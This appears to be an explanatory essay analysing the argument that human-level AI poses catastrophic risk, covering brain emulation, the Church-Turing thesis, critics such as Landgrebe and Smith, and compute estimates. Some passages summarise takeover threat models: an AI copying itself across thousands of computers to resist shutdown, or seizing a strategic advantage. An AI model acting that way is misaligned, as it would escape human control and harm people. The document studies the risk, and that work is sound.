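# Human-level intelligence as evidence for catastrophic AI risk

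## What is the argument from human intelligence to catastrophic AI risk?

The argument from human intelligence to catastrophic AI risk starts from the fact that human brains are physical objects that produce human intelligence. Many writers conclude from this that a machine could be as intelligent as a person. Some add that such machines could cause a disaster on the scale of a world war or worse, even if none of them became smarter than a capable person, because people could copy them in large numbers, run them fast and make them work together.

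The step from brains to machines relies on an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by pointing to a case of it. In an interview with the Google executive James Manyika, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, calls the human brain the only known existence proof that general intelligence is possible (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), where he reports a strong scientific consensus that machines with general intelligence are possible.

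There is much less agreement about whether such machines would lead to disaster. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini found little consensus about how likely a catastrophe is. A few pessimists expect human extinction by default, while some critics doubt that the danger deserves special attention.

### The six premises

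Written out in full, the argument has six premises.

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. Some machine could do what the brain does.
3. People can find and build such a machine.
4. Human-level machines could be numerous, fast and cheap.
5. Together they could overpower humanity or do catastrophic harm.
6. Some of them would pursue such ends, or people would use them for such ends, and safeguards would not stop them.

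The conclusion is that human-level machines carry a real risk of catastrophe, even if no machine is smarter than a person. A catastrophe in this way requires every premise to be true, so it is no more probable than the least probable premise. If a premise is false, AI might still cause a catastrophe in another way.

The argument also assumes that someone will build the machines. The machine learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna thought this likely. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), she pointed out that researchers, companies and governments all have professional or economic reasons to make AI as powerful as possible, as quickly as possible. Bales and colleagues note that some leading companies state this aim openly.

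The existence of human intelligence supports some of these premises much more than others. It bears most directly on premise 2, that some machine could do what the brain does. The philosopher David Chalmers has given formal arguments for this step. It gives weaker support to premise 3, because the fact that the brain evolved doesn't show us how to build another. It gives almost no support to premise 4, about numbers, speed and cost, because nobody can copy a brain or run one at ten times its normal speed. Support for that premise has to come from what engineers know about computers.

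Premise 5 uses human intelligence again, this time as evidence of how much harm an intellect of that level can do. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a summary of a longer paper on routes to disaster, gives the example of nuclear weapons. A person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war. This is true, but the danger comes from the office and the weapons, which states entrust to very few people. A machine of the same intelligence would first have to gain access to something comparably destructive.

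### Human-level AI, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly any intellectual task a capable person could do remotely on a computer. Many writers instead use the term general AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some define it more strictly than others. Krakovna requires a system that can perform most tasks that humans can. Hassabis requires every cognitive capability of the human mind, including the ability to make the kind of leap that Albert Einstein made. He suggests training a system only on material from 1910 or earlier and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

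A machine could fail Hassabis's test and still do the daily work of a good programmer or a skilled fraudster. The argument for catastrophic risk requires only this lower level of ability, and it doesn't require consciousness. Bales and colleagues make this point about machines that might seize power, arguing that what matters is whether a system is good at the tasks that help it gain power.

Sotala defines a catastrophe as something that does serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and kills ten million people or more. Ten million is a little over 0.1% of the people now alive, so humanity could recover from such a catastrophe.

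An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives two examples besides extinction: an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. A regime that took over the world with little bloodshed and never fell would ruin humanity's prospects without reaching Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths, so existential catastrophes are not simply the catastrophes that kill the most people.

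Authors use the term "catastrophic risk" differently. Bales and colleagues use it for both globally devastating harm and threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. Estimates of "catastrophe" in different works may therefore measure quite different things.

The two outcomes in premise 5, overpowering humanity and doing catastrophic harm, require different amounts of power. To overpower humanity, machines would need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. They could do catastrophic harm with only a major strategic advantage, Sotala's term for a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. Sotala imagines an AI with a major but not decisive advantage that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions of people without wiping out humanity.

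### Possible, feasible and probable

Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, whether or not anyone can bring it about. It is feasible if people could achieve it with methods and resources they could actually have. Its probability also depends on things such as what people want and what obstacles they face.

Suppose a woman eats a remarkable cake in a restaurant. The cake shows that such a cake is possible, but not that she could bake one at home with no recipe and an ordinary oven. Even if she could, she might not have the time or inclination to bake one this month. The restaurant's cake is also poor evidence about whether her guests would fall ill from eating hers.

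The human brain can establish that human-level intelligence is physically possible. Premise 3 is the further claim that building machines with such intelligence is feasible, and people who accept the possibility can reasonably disagree about this. Premises 4 and 5 concern what the machines could do once they existed, and premise 6 concerns what some of them would do. The argument also needs an estimate of how likely all this is before it can support a conclusion about risk. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments in their review as aiming to show plausibility, rather than proof or a very high probability.

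### Early statements, from Turing to Hawking

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave an early version of premises 1 to 3 in *Can digital computers think?* (Turing 1951), a talk that the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951. He reasoned from what he called the universality of digital computers. With the right program, a digital computer can imitate any machine that takes in data and later prints out results, by working out what that machine would print and then printing the same. Turing concluded that if brains are "a sort of machine", a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

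In his talk, Turing states the assumptions behind this reasoning. One is that calculation can predict what a brain will do, at least in principle. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules this out. Another is that the computer has enough speed and storage. Turing guessed that it would have to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer of the day, unless engineers found better ways to store information.

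The harder problem was that nobody knew what program to write. Turing compared the situation to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, short of paper and with no idea what to put on it. He agreed with what he thought was the wisest criticism of the phrase "electronic brain", that people did not yet know how to program one, but he still expected somebody to find the program.

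In the same talk, Turing remarked that pigs or rats might one day supersede humanity. He considered this theoretical possibility hardly controversial, but said people don't worry about it because they have lived with these animals for so long without seeing their intelligence increase much. He took the danger from machines more seriously, and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

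In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on the BBC discussion programme The '51 Society, Turing (1951) supposed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were a genuine possibility and considered what might follow. He reasoned that such machines would not die and could grow cleverer by talking to one another, and concluded that people should sooner or later "expect the machines to take control". Turing expected the machines to become more intelligent than people, but part of his reasoning would also apply to machines of human-level intelligence, since they too could outlive people and confer with one another.

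The physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek gave a widely quoted modern statement of the argument in *Stephen Hawking* (2014), an article for the British newspaper The Independent. They wrote that no physical law rules out matter that could "perform even more advanced computations than the arrangements of particles in human brains".

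This claims more than the brain demonstrates, which is only that human-level computation is possible. The stronger claim may well be true. Krakovna saw no particular reason to regard humans as the pinnacle of intelligence, since a machine could escape biological constraints and have more computing power, memory and speed. But that is an argument from engineering, so anyone who rejects it can still accept the brain as proof that human-level machines are possible.

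### The assumption of no further growth

Hawking and colleagues also described machines that repeatedly improve their own design, an idea they credited to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. The expected result is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

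The idea requires machine intelligence to grow a great deal. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites a model of Bostrom's in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to grant for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that such growth will follow. He argues that it is not enough to show that this growth is physically possible, because such an extraordinary claim needs strong positive evidence that the growth will happen.

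Doubts of this sort easily spread to AI risk as a whole. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper presents this step as natural, because Bostrom and others argued from explosive growth to a threat of extinction, and a reader who stops believing in the growth may stop believing in the threat. Krakovna had objected to a cruder form of this move in 2015. She described sceptics who say that an intelligence explosion sounds like science fiction and conclude that there is little to worry about. Krakovna thought an explosion relatively likely, though not inevitable, but she also thought general AI would pose an existential risk even if an explosion were impossible. Several of her reasons concern the goals that machines would adopt. Another is that a general AI with internet access could break into thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, which would make it very hard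 to shut down.

The blog post *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (AlexMennen, 2017) explains how an AI might gain power before any intelligence explosion. An explosion would begin once AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI, while AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage once it is sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world to its ends. Nobody knows which skill will come more easily to machines, so either event could happen first. The post also concedes that an AI that had not gone through an explosion would have a smaller lead over people, so its attempt to take over would be more likely to fail and efforts to contain it would be more useful.

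Both writers leave room for machines that gradually pass the human level. Krakovna expected developers to keep improving their systems, and AlexMennen had in mind an AI with somewhat superhuman abilities in some fields. Under the stricter assumption of no further growth, no single machine ever exceeds human ability, though machines may become faster and more numerous. This allowance for speed matters because a machine that works ten times as fast as a person finishes ten weeks' work in one. Under the assumption, that is a larger amount of human-level work, though some would already call it superhuman. The assumption rules out only thoughts that no capable person could have reached.

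The assumption is doubtful as a forecast. The essay *The Problem* argues against it on the grounds that machines already write far faster than people and would keep that advantage once they matched human ability in other respects, and that people or the machines themselves could quickly redesign the machines' software.

The assumption of no further growth is more useful as a test of whether the argument depends on an intelligence explosion. If the six premises hold up under it, a critic who has refuted the explosion still has to find fault with one of them. If they don't, objections to the explosion like Thorstad's also undermine the argument for catastrophic risk.

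The assumption also rules out one way machines could come to power that Bales and colleagues describe, which is through abilities far beyond those of any human. Machines could still gain power through sheer numbers, as the writer Holden Karnofsky has argued, or people could willingly hand it to them because they are useful, as when an army gives an AI control of its drones.

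## Does the brain show that a machine could match it?

If the brain is a physical system, then at least one kind of physical system has human intelligence. But nobody built it, and it consists of living cells. Premise 2 is that some machine could do what the brain does, and how much this adds to premise 1 depends on what counts as a machine. An artificial brain with the same molecules in the same arrangement would presumably work as well as a natural one, so if it counts as a machine, premise 2 follows almost immediately from premise 1. However, the argument for catastrophic risk later relies on machines that people can copy and speed up, so it matters whether a digital computer in particular could match a brain.

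### Chalmers's emulation argument

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gives the following argument based on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

- The human brain is a machine.
- People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.
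- Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using their capacity to create such a system, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully. Every other organ of the body appears to be such a machine, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. For the premise about capacity, he argues that any machine can be emulated by simulating its smallest physical processes, which can be done as closely as anyone likes. He adds that people keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems, with no limit in sight. The last premise is largely a matter of definition, because an emulation approximately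 reproduces patterns of human behaviour, and Chalmers counts a system that behaves this way as intelligent.

The premise about capacity claims that emulating a brain is both possible in principle and feasible. The point about the smallest physical processes supports only the claim that it is possible, because simulating every particle in a brain might need more computing power than anyone will ever have. Premise 2 needs only that claim, so it could be true even if nobody ever emulates a brain.

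One way to reject the argument is to deny that the brain is a machine. Dualists in the tradition of René Descartes hold that a nonphysical mind influences what the brain does. If they're right, a simulation of the brain's physical parts would leave out something that affects behaviour. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this one. He thinks the evidence so far suggests that the brain is mechanical, though not conclusively.

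Other critics accept that the brain is physical but think that emulating it would miss something. Awret (2012) reports two such objections in *Introduction*, which opens a journal symposium on Chalmers's article. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield holds that the brain doesn't work by computation, and the AI researcher Francis Heylighen holds that it is inseparable from its surroundings. Chalmers's reply to the symposium, which has the same main title as his original article, *The Singularity*, answers that his argument doesn't equate intelligence with processing information. If a body and a culture are essential to intelligence, people could give the machine a robot body and companions, or simulate the brain's surroundings as well, which would take more computing power but wouldn't change the argument.

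### The Church-Turing thesis and Deutsch's principle

Many writers have cited the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the mathematician Alonzo Church put forward in 1936, to support the claim that a computer could simulate a brain. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite set of rules. The thesis is that a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person can do by rote, following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Turing also proved that a single Turing machine, called a universal machine, can do the work of any other. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary computer is a universal machine.

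The Church-Turing thesis does not imply that a computer can simulate a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes this inference as a widespread mistake, because the thesis is about human clerks, not physical objects in general. No Turing machine can compute certain well-defined functions, such as the halting function, which determines whether any given Turing machine will ever stop. If the brain's workings depended on a function like this, no Turing machine could simulate the brain exactly, but the Church-Turing thesis would still be true. The entry treats it as an open question whether a completed neuroscience will need such functions.

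The inference therefore needs a claim about physics. Deutsch (1985) supplied one in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. The claim, now often called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is that a universal computing machine working "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the original system. If that system behaves randomly, the computer must produce each result with the same probability as the system does.

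Turing's machine doesn't satisfy this principle in classical physics, because a classical object can be in a continuous range of states, and there are more of these than there are finite inputs for the machine's tape. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as physicists know, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It can compute only the functions of whole numbers that a Turing machine can, though it can do some tasks faster. An ordinary computer can only approximate a continuous system, but that may be enough for emulation, since Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour.

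The brain is a finite physical system, and a universal computer can simulate any such system, so it can simulate the brain. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch concluded from the universality of computation that artificial general intelligence "must be possible", given enough time and memory. He also wrote that the field had made no progress in six decades. He saw no conflict between the two statements, because proving that a program exists doesn't show how to write it.

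Deutsch compares his principle, which he doesn't present as a theorem, to the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute that law, but physicists would give it up if a well-tested theory contradicted it. The principle is therefore only as secure as current physics. Researchers have speculated for more than fifty years about physical processes that could compute what no Turing machine can, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody knows whether the universe allows them. Even if it does, the conclusion about brains would fail only if human intelligence depended on such a process. Deutsch writes in the Oxford Martin School essay that he and most researchers in the quantum theory of computation find this implausible.

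### Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that the human mind goes beyond computation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument, which relies on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed that no consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system can prove its own consistency, meaning that its rules never lead to a contradiction. Lucas and Penrose argue that people with enough insight can still see that many such systems are consistent, and so know something the systems can't prove. They infer that no computer, which works by formal rules, could match the human mind.

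The comparison holds the computer to a stricter standard than the people. Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove by its own rules, but the people in the example haven't proved anything by those rules either. They have made a judgement, which could be wrong, and a computer can also output judgements it hasn't proved. To show that people surpass every computer, Lucas and Penrose would have to show that a person could recognise the consistency of whatever vast system describes that person's own reasoning. That people can do this for simple systems is little evidence that they could do it for that one.

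Chalmers also thinks the argument from Gödel fails, but he gives a reply that works even if that argument succeeds. Penrose holds that the brain is a mechanical system that exploits quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If so, engineers might build an artificial system that exploits them too. Chalmers's argument doesn't require the machine to be a classical computer, or even a computer.

This reply protects premise 2 but makes premise 4 harder to support. People can copy a program exactly and run it on a faster chip, but they might not be able to do the same with a device that relied on delicate quantum states, since an unknown quantum state can't be copied exactly. If Penrose were right, machines could still match human beings, but it would be much less clear that they could be numerous, fast and cheap, as premise 4 requires.

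The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a different objection. In the early 1970s, many AI researchers tried to write down the rules of human reasoning as operations on symbols, and Dreyfus argued that human thought doesn't work this way. Chalmers replies that the brain may still be a mechanical system whose processes lie below the level of symbols, as in a network of simple connected units. Language models are networks of this sort. Their abilities come from numbers that training adjusts, not from rules of thought that programmers write. A computer still follows rules when it runs the network, but these are rules for arithmetic rather than the rules of reasoning that Dreyfus objected to.

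### Searle, Block and behaviour without a mind

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine could behave like a person without having a mind. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese, he looks up which characters to send back, and his answers are so good that they take him for a Chinese speaker. He still doesn't understand a word, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Block imagined the people of China communicating by radio to act as the neurons of a single brain. He doubted that the nation as a whole would have experiences.

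Neither thought experiment gives a reason to doubt that a machine could do what a person does, since both assume that the behaviour is right. Searle even accepted most of what the emulation argument needs. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes him as writing that "our bodies with our brains" are machines. He later wrote that a digital computer could simulate the operations of the brain, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he based this on a mistaken version of the Church-Turing thesis.

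Unlike Searle and Block, Chalmers thinks that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have the important inner aspects of mentality. But he sets this dispute aside and measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, because systems with sufficiently impressive outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from non-ergodicity

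In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept materialism but hold that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They call their position "nomological monism" and describe it as a strict version of materialism. The paper defends a book they first published in 2022.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if somebody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of it, because computers run algorithms and algorithms implement models. Some systems are easy to model because explicit equations capture their behaviour. Complex systems, by contrast, evolve, constantly exchange energy with their surroundings, behave differently in different contexts and have no fixed range of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith regard a human being in a natural and social environment as a complex system, and hold that mathematics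 can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes. Faster computers wouldn't help, because they would still lack an adequate model.

The argument's central formal claim is that complex systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in a single history equals the average across all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest. Over a long enough time, each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so a long record of one molecule shows the same distribution of positions as a snapshot of them all. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages can differ, and what happens in one history depends on how it began and what has happened since.

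They illustrate this with a gamble that they take from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor across all players is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But over a long series of rounds, a single player wins about half the time, and the typical factor per round is

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.95.

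The typical player therefore loses about 5% a round. A player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $90. After 100 rounds with 50 wins, the player has about 50 cents, while the average across all possible players is over $13,000. A few extremely lucky players account for nearly all of that average, and almost everyone else is ruined.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that the same difficulty undermines machine learning. Training adjusts a model until it makes few errors on a sample of data. A low error rate on the sample is good evidence of a low error rate in future only if the future data come from the same probability distribution. Human behaviour and its surroundings keep producing new kinds of situations, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample could be adequate. They also criticise the benchmarks that companies use to show progress, but concede that flawed benchmarks wouldn't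 prove their thesis.

The gamble is an awkward example for Landgrebe and Smith because it is non-ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic describe both the average player and the typical one. They anticipate this and answer that the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems. That may be right, but then non-ergodicity alone doesn't put a process beyond mathematics. The other properties of complex systems would have to do so, and the paper lists them without proving that they rule out an adequate model.

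### Their three points against the simulation argument

Landgrebe and Smith object to the argument from Deutsch's principle because the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. They add that modern physics provides only very incomplete models of nature, most of which apply to artificial or highly idealised settings. Deutsch would agree that his principle isn't a theorem. But gaps in physics are not evidence that the brain is an exception to the principle, and Landgrebe and Smith don't identify any process in the brain that a computer couldn't simulate if we knew the equations governing it.

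They next object that the argument assumes information nobody could obtain. Simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require knowing the equation that governs it, the initial quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and a description of the environment, with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. No one has such a model or any way to measure the starting state.

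This is a strong objection to simulating a particular brain particle by particle, but not to the physical possibility of a machine that matches the brain. Landgrebe and Smith say they don't claim the dynamics would be uncomputable once known. They also say that simulation could be possible in principle even if, as they believe, the models can't be obtained in practice. In the terms used here, they deny that human-level AI is feasible, so their argument counts much more against premise 3, that people can find and build such a machine, than against premise 2.

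Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one history of a non-ergodic system and wouldn't provide a model that predicts what happens in an open environment. This is true, but a human brain doesn't provide such a model either. If a simulated brain were as good as the original at dealing with events it hadn't predicted, it would be as intelligent as the original.

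### Does the machine need a perfect model?

An emulation could match a brain's intelligence without predicting what that brain will do. A weather program can't predict whether it will rain in a certain town in three months, because tiny errors in its starting data grow too quickly, but it can still produce three months of realistic weather. Similarly, an emulated brain might soon start to think different thoughts from the original and still think just as well.

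Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, made a similar point in a review of the book's first edition. He argued that there is no generic human brain for a machine to copy, and that a machine only has to get within the range of human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine to replace people in complex tasks. Rapaport asked whether people in such situations always make exact predictions themselves. In driving, for example, he thought a machine would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if it had some new kinds of accidents.

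Landgrebe and Smith doubt that an approximation of the brain would be good enough. They argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, and note that psychoactive drugs impair the brain even though they disturb it only partially. This shows that some small changes do a lot of damage. But brains also differ from one another in countless details, and every brain changes throughout life, usually without any loss of general intelligence, so some details must matter much less than others. Nobody yet knows which ones an emulation could safely omit.

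People also cope with non-ergodic surroundings, although they have no adequate mathematical model of them. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and even define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to such surroundings without preparation. But if the brain is a physical system that can do this without a perfect model, then a perfect model isn't necessary. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that computers can only run algorithms, and that brains don't run them at all. They would then have to explain why an algorithm can't cope imperfectly, as people do. Rapaport asks whether people have "some mysterious, vitalistic ability" that machines can't have, and a materialist can't easily answer yes.

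A machine also needn't be a model of a brain. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith treat software emulation of the human neurocognitive system as the only way to engineer human-level intelligence. Rapaport objects that AI researchers want a system that can do what the brain does, which may not require copying how the brain does it. He compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is with a ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. He also quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers.

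The 2026 paper partly answers this, since its argument about training data applies to any system that learns, whether or not it resembles a brain. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines won't be able to cope with sequences of text that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, the prediction is already false, because almost any long request to a language model is a sequence nobody has written before, and the models routinely give sensible answers. The prediction could still be true of situations that differ more deeply from the training data, but only tests of machines can settle that.

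Rapaport's most general criticism is that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without proving it. To prove that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, mathematicians showed that such an algorithm would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in Landgrebe and Smith's book. He finds evidence that no currently known method can fully model a complex system, and an appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics wouldn't come. He suggests that people who lived before Newton and Leibniz might have said the same about physics. In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith offer a prediction about mathematicians instead of a proof, writing that they "do not think" the human mind can create the mathematics required.

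Rapaport doesn't show that a partial model would be enough. He considers it an important question how small the gap between a model and the world must be before a machine can operate in the world. His review refutes the claimed proof that human-level AI is impossible, but it may still be too difficult for people to achieve.

### How far brain emulation has got

Progress in brain emulation gives some idea of that difficulty. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field as of September 2025 and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

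They distinguish emulation from simulation more strictly than Chalmers does. In their usage, a simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Premise 2 requires only a machine that matches human abilities, so a simulation would be enough.

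To emulate a brain, researchers must record its activity, map its structure and build a working model from the results. They have got furthest with very small animals. They have mapped all the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and models based on this map reproduce specific behaviours in a simulated body. The whole brain of the adult fruit fly has been mapped several times, and models of it reproduce the known activity of some circuits. Researchers have also imaged several whole brains of larval zebrafish in enough detail to show individual connections, but were still correcting the resulting maps in 2025.

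The mouse is much harder. Researchers can record from about a million neurons in its cortex at once, out of some 70 million in the whole brain. The images for mapping even a small mammal's brain can take up an exabyte, which is a billion gigabytes. Mapping costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish, but at that price mapping a mouse brain would still cost around $7 billion.

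Computers have already run simulations that approach the human brain in size, but with simplified neurons. Lack of data is a bigger obstacle than size. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have very rarely measured both the structure and the activity of the same animal's brain, and can't yet work out what a circuit does from its wiring alone. No one has simultaneously recorded every electrical signal from more than 90% of any animal's neurons. The field also has no standard test of whether an emulation is faithful, and Zanichelli and colleagues still regard validated emulations of the worm, the fly and the zebrafish as future work.

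This record is compatible with Chalmers's argument, which allows centuries. In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers guessed that people would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the remaining details inside neurons and one more for the body and its surroundings, and called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". If brain emulation were the only route to human-level AI, we could reasonably expect a long wait.

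### How much computing power matches a brain?

A machine that matches the brain without copying it would still need enough computing power. Carlsmith (2020) tried to estimate the amount in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second.

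Carlsmith gave most weight to estimates of the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks. He also scaled up from artificial systems that do the work of one part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex. A third method set an upper limit using the brain's energy consumption and the minimum energy that computation physically requires. He briefly discussed a fourth, based on how much information the brain's parts send one another.

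He found it plausible that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and less than 10% likely that a machine would need more than 10²¹. In 2020, an advanced chip that cost about $10,000 could perform roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten would have reached 10¹⁵. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷, so reaching 10²¹ would have taken about 2,500 Fugakus.

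These figures assume that most of what happens in a brain doesn't affect how well it performs tasks. Tracking the brain's 10²⁶ particles would take far more operations. Carlsmith describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns that the experts he spoke to may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates. His figures also aren't evidence for premise 2, because he assumes from the start that a powerful enough computer could perform any cognitive task that the brain can.

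Besides arithmetic, a computer needs memory, communication between chips, and the right software. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who reported that his brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its connections. He didn't have that much memory, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. Carlsmith assumed that memory and communication would be adequate, and he didn't address how hard it would be to create the software. Turing thought in 1951 that creating the software was the harder problem.

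## If such a machine is possible, can people find and build it?

Premise 3 is that people can find and build a machine that matches the brain. The brain itself is weak evidence for this, because nobody designed it. Some supporters of the premise argue that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who can plan ahead, probably can too. Critics reply that the right program could exist and still be far too hard for people to find. In 2024, a group of cognitive scientists published what they described as a mathematical proof of this for machines that learn from human behaviour.

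### The argument from evolution

Besides his argument from brain emulation, Chalmers gave a short argument from evolution, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out like this:

- Evolution produced human intelligence, by mechanical and non-miraculous means.
- If evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
- Therefore, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

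The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar argument in 1976, comparing intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. He thought that examples of intelligence in nature should likewise give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order".

Like Fredkin's remark about feathers, the comparison suggests that engineers needn't copy nature's designs. But the example of birds doesn't support the words "in short order". Leonardo da Vinci studied birds closely and designed flying machines, but he had no engine, and the Wright brothers didn't fly until about four centuries later.

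Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution could support premise 3 in two ways. One is that its success might show that intelligence isn't very hard to design, so engineers can expect to do it by some method of their own. This assumes that a problem evolution can solve isn't extremely difficult for engineers, and evidence for that has to come from somewhere other than evolution. Anyone confident that engineers could also solve problems too hard for evolution wouldn't need the evolutionary argument at all.

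Alternatively, engineers could repeat evolution on a computer. A genetic algorithm makes many slightly different versions of a program, tests them, keeps the best and starts again from those. Nobody would have to understand intelligence to produce it this way, but the process would take a great deal of computing power.

### How much computing power would it take to repeat evolution?

Shulman and Bostrom made a rough estimate. They counted only the evolution of nervous systems, because engineers who have electricity don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a living cell. They then asked what it would cost to simulate all the neurons of all the animals that lived during that time, using these figures:

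- **Neurons alive at any one time:** about 10²⁵. There are some 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10²⁴. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to allow for other animals.
- **Time:** a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, squeezed into one year of computing.
- **Cost of simulating one neuron:** about 1,000 FLOP/s for a very simple model, and 1.2 million for a realistic model of the neuron's electrical activity. A still more detailed model could cost 10,000 times as much as the realistic one. A model that treats many neurons as a group could cost a thousandth as much as the simple one.

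With the most detailed model, the computer would need about

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s.

Shulman and Bostrom give the full range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, although even the model on their list that needs the least computing power gives a total of about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful roughly every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply computing power by about 10¹⁵, which would bring a supercomputer only to the bottom of the range.

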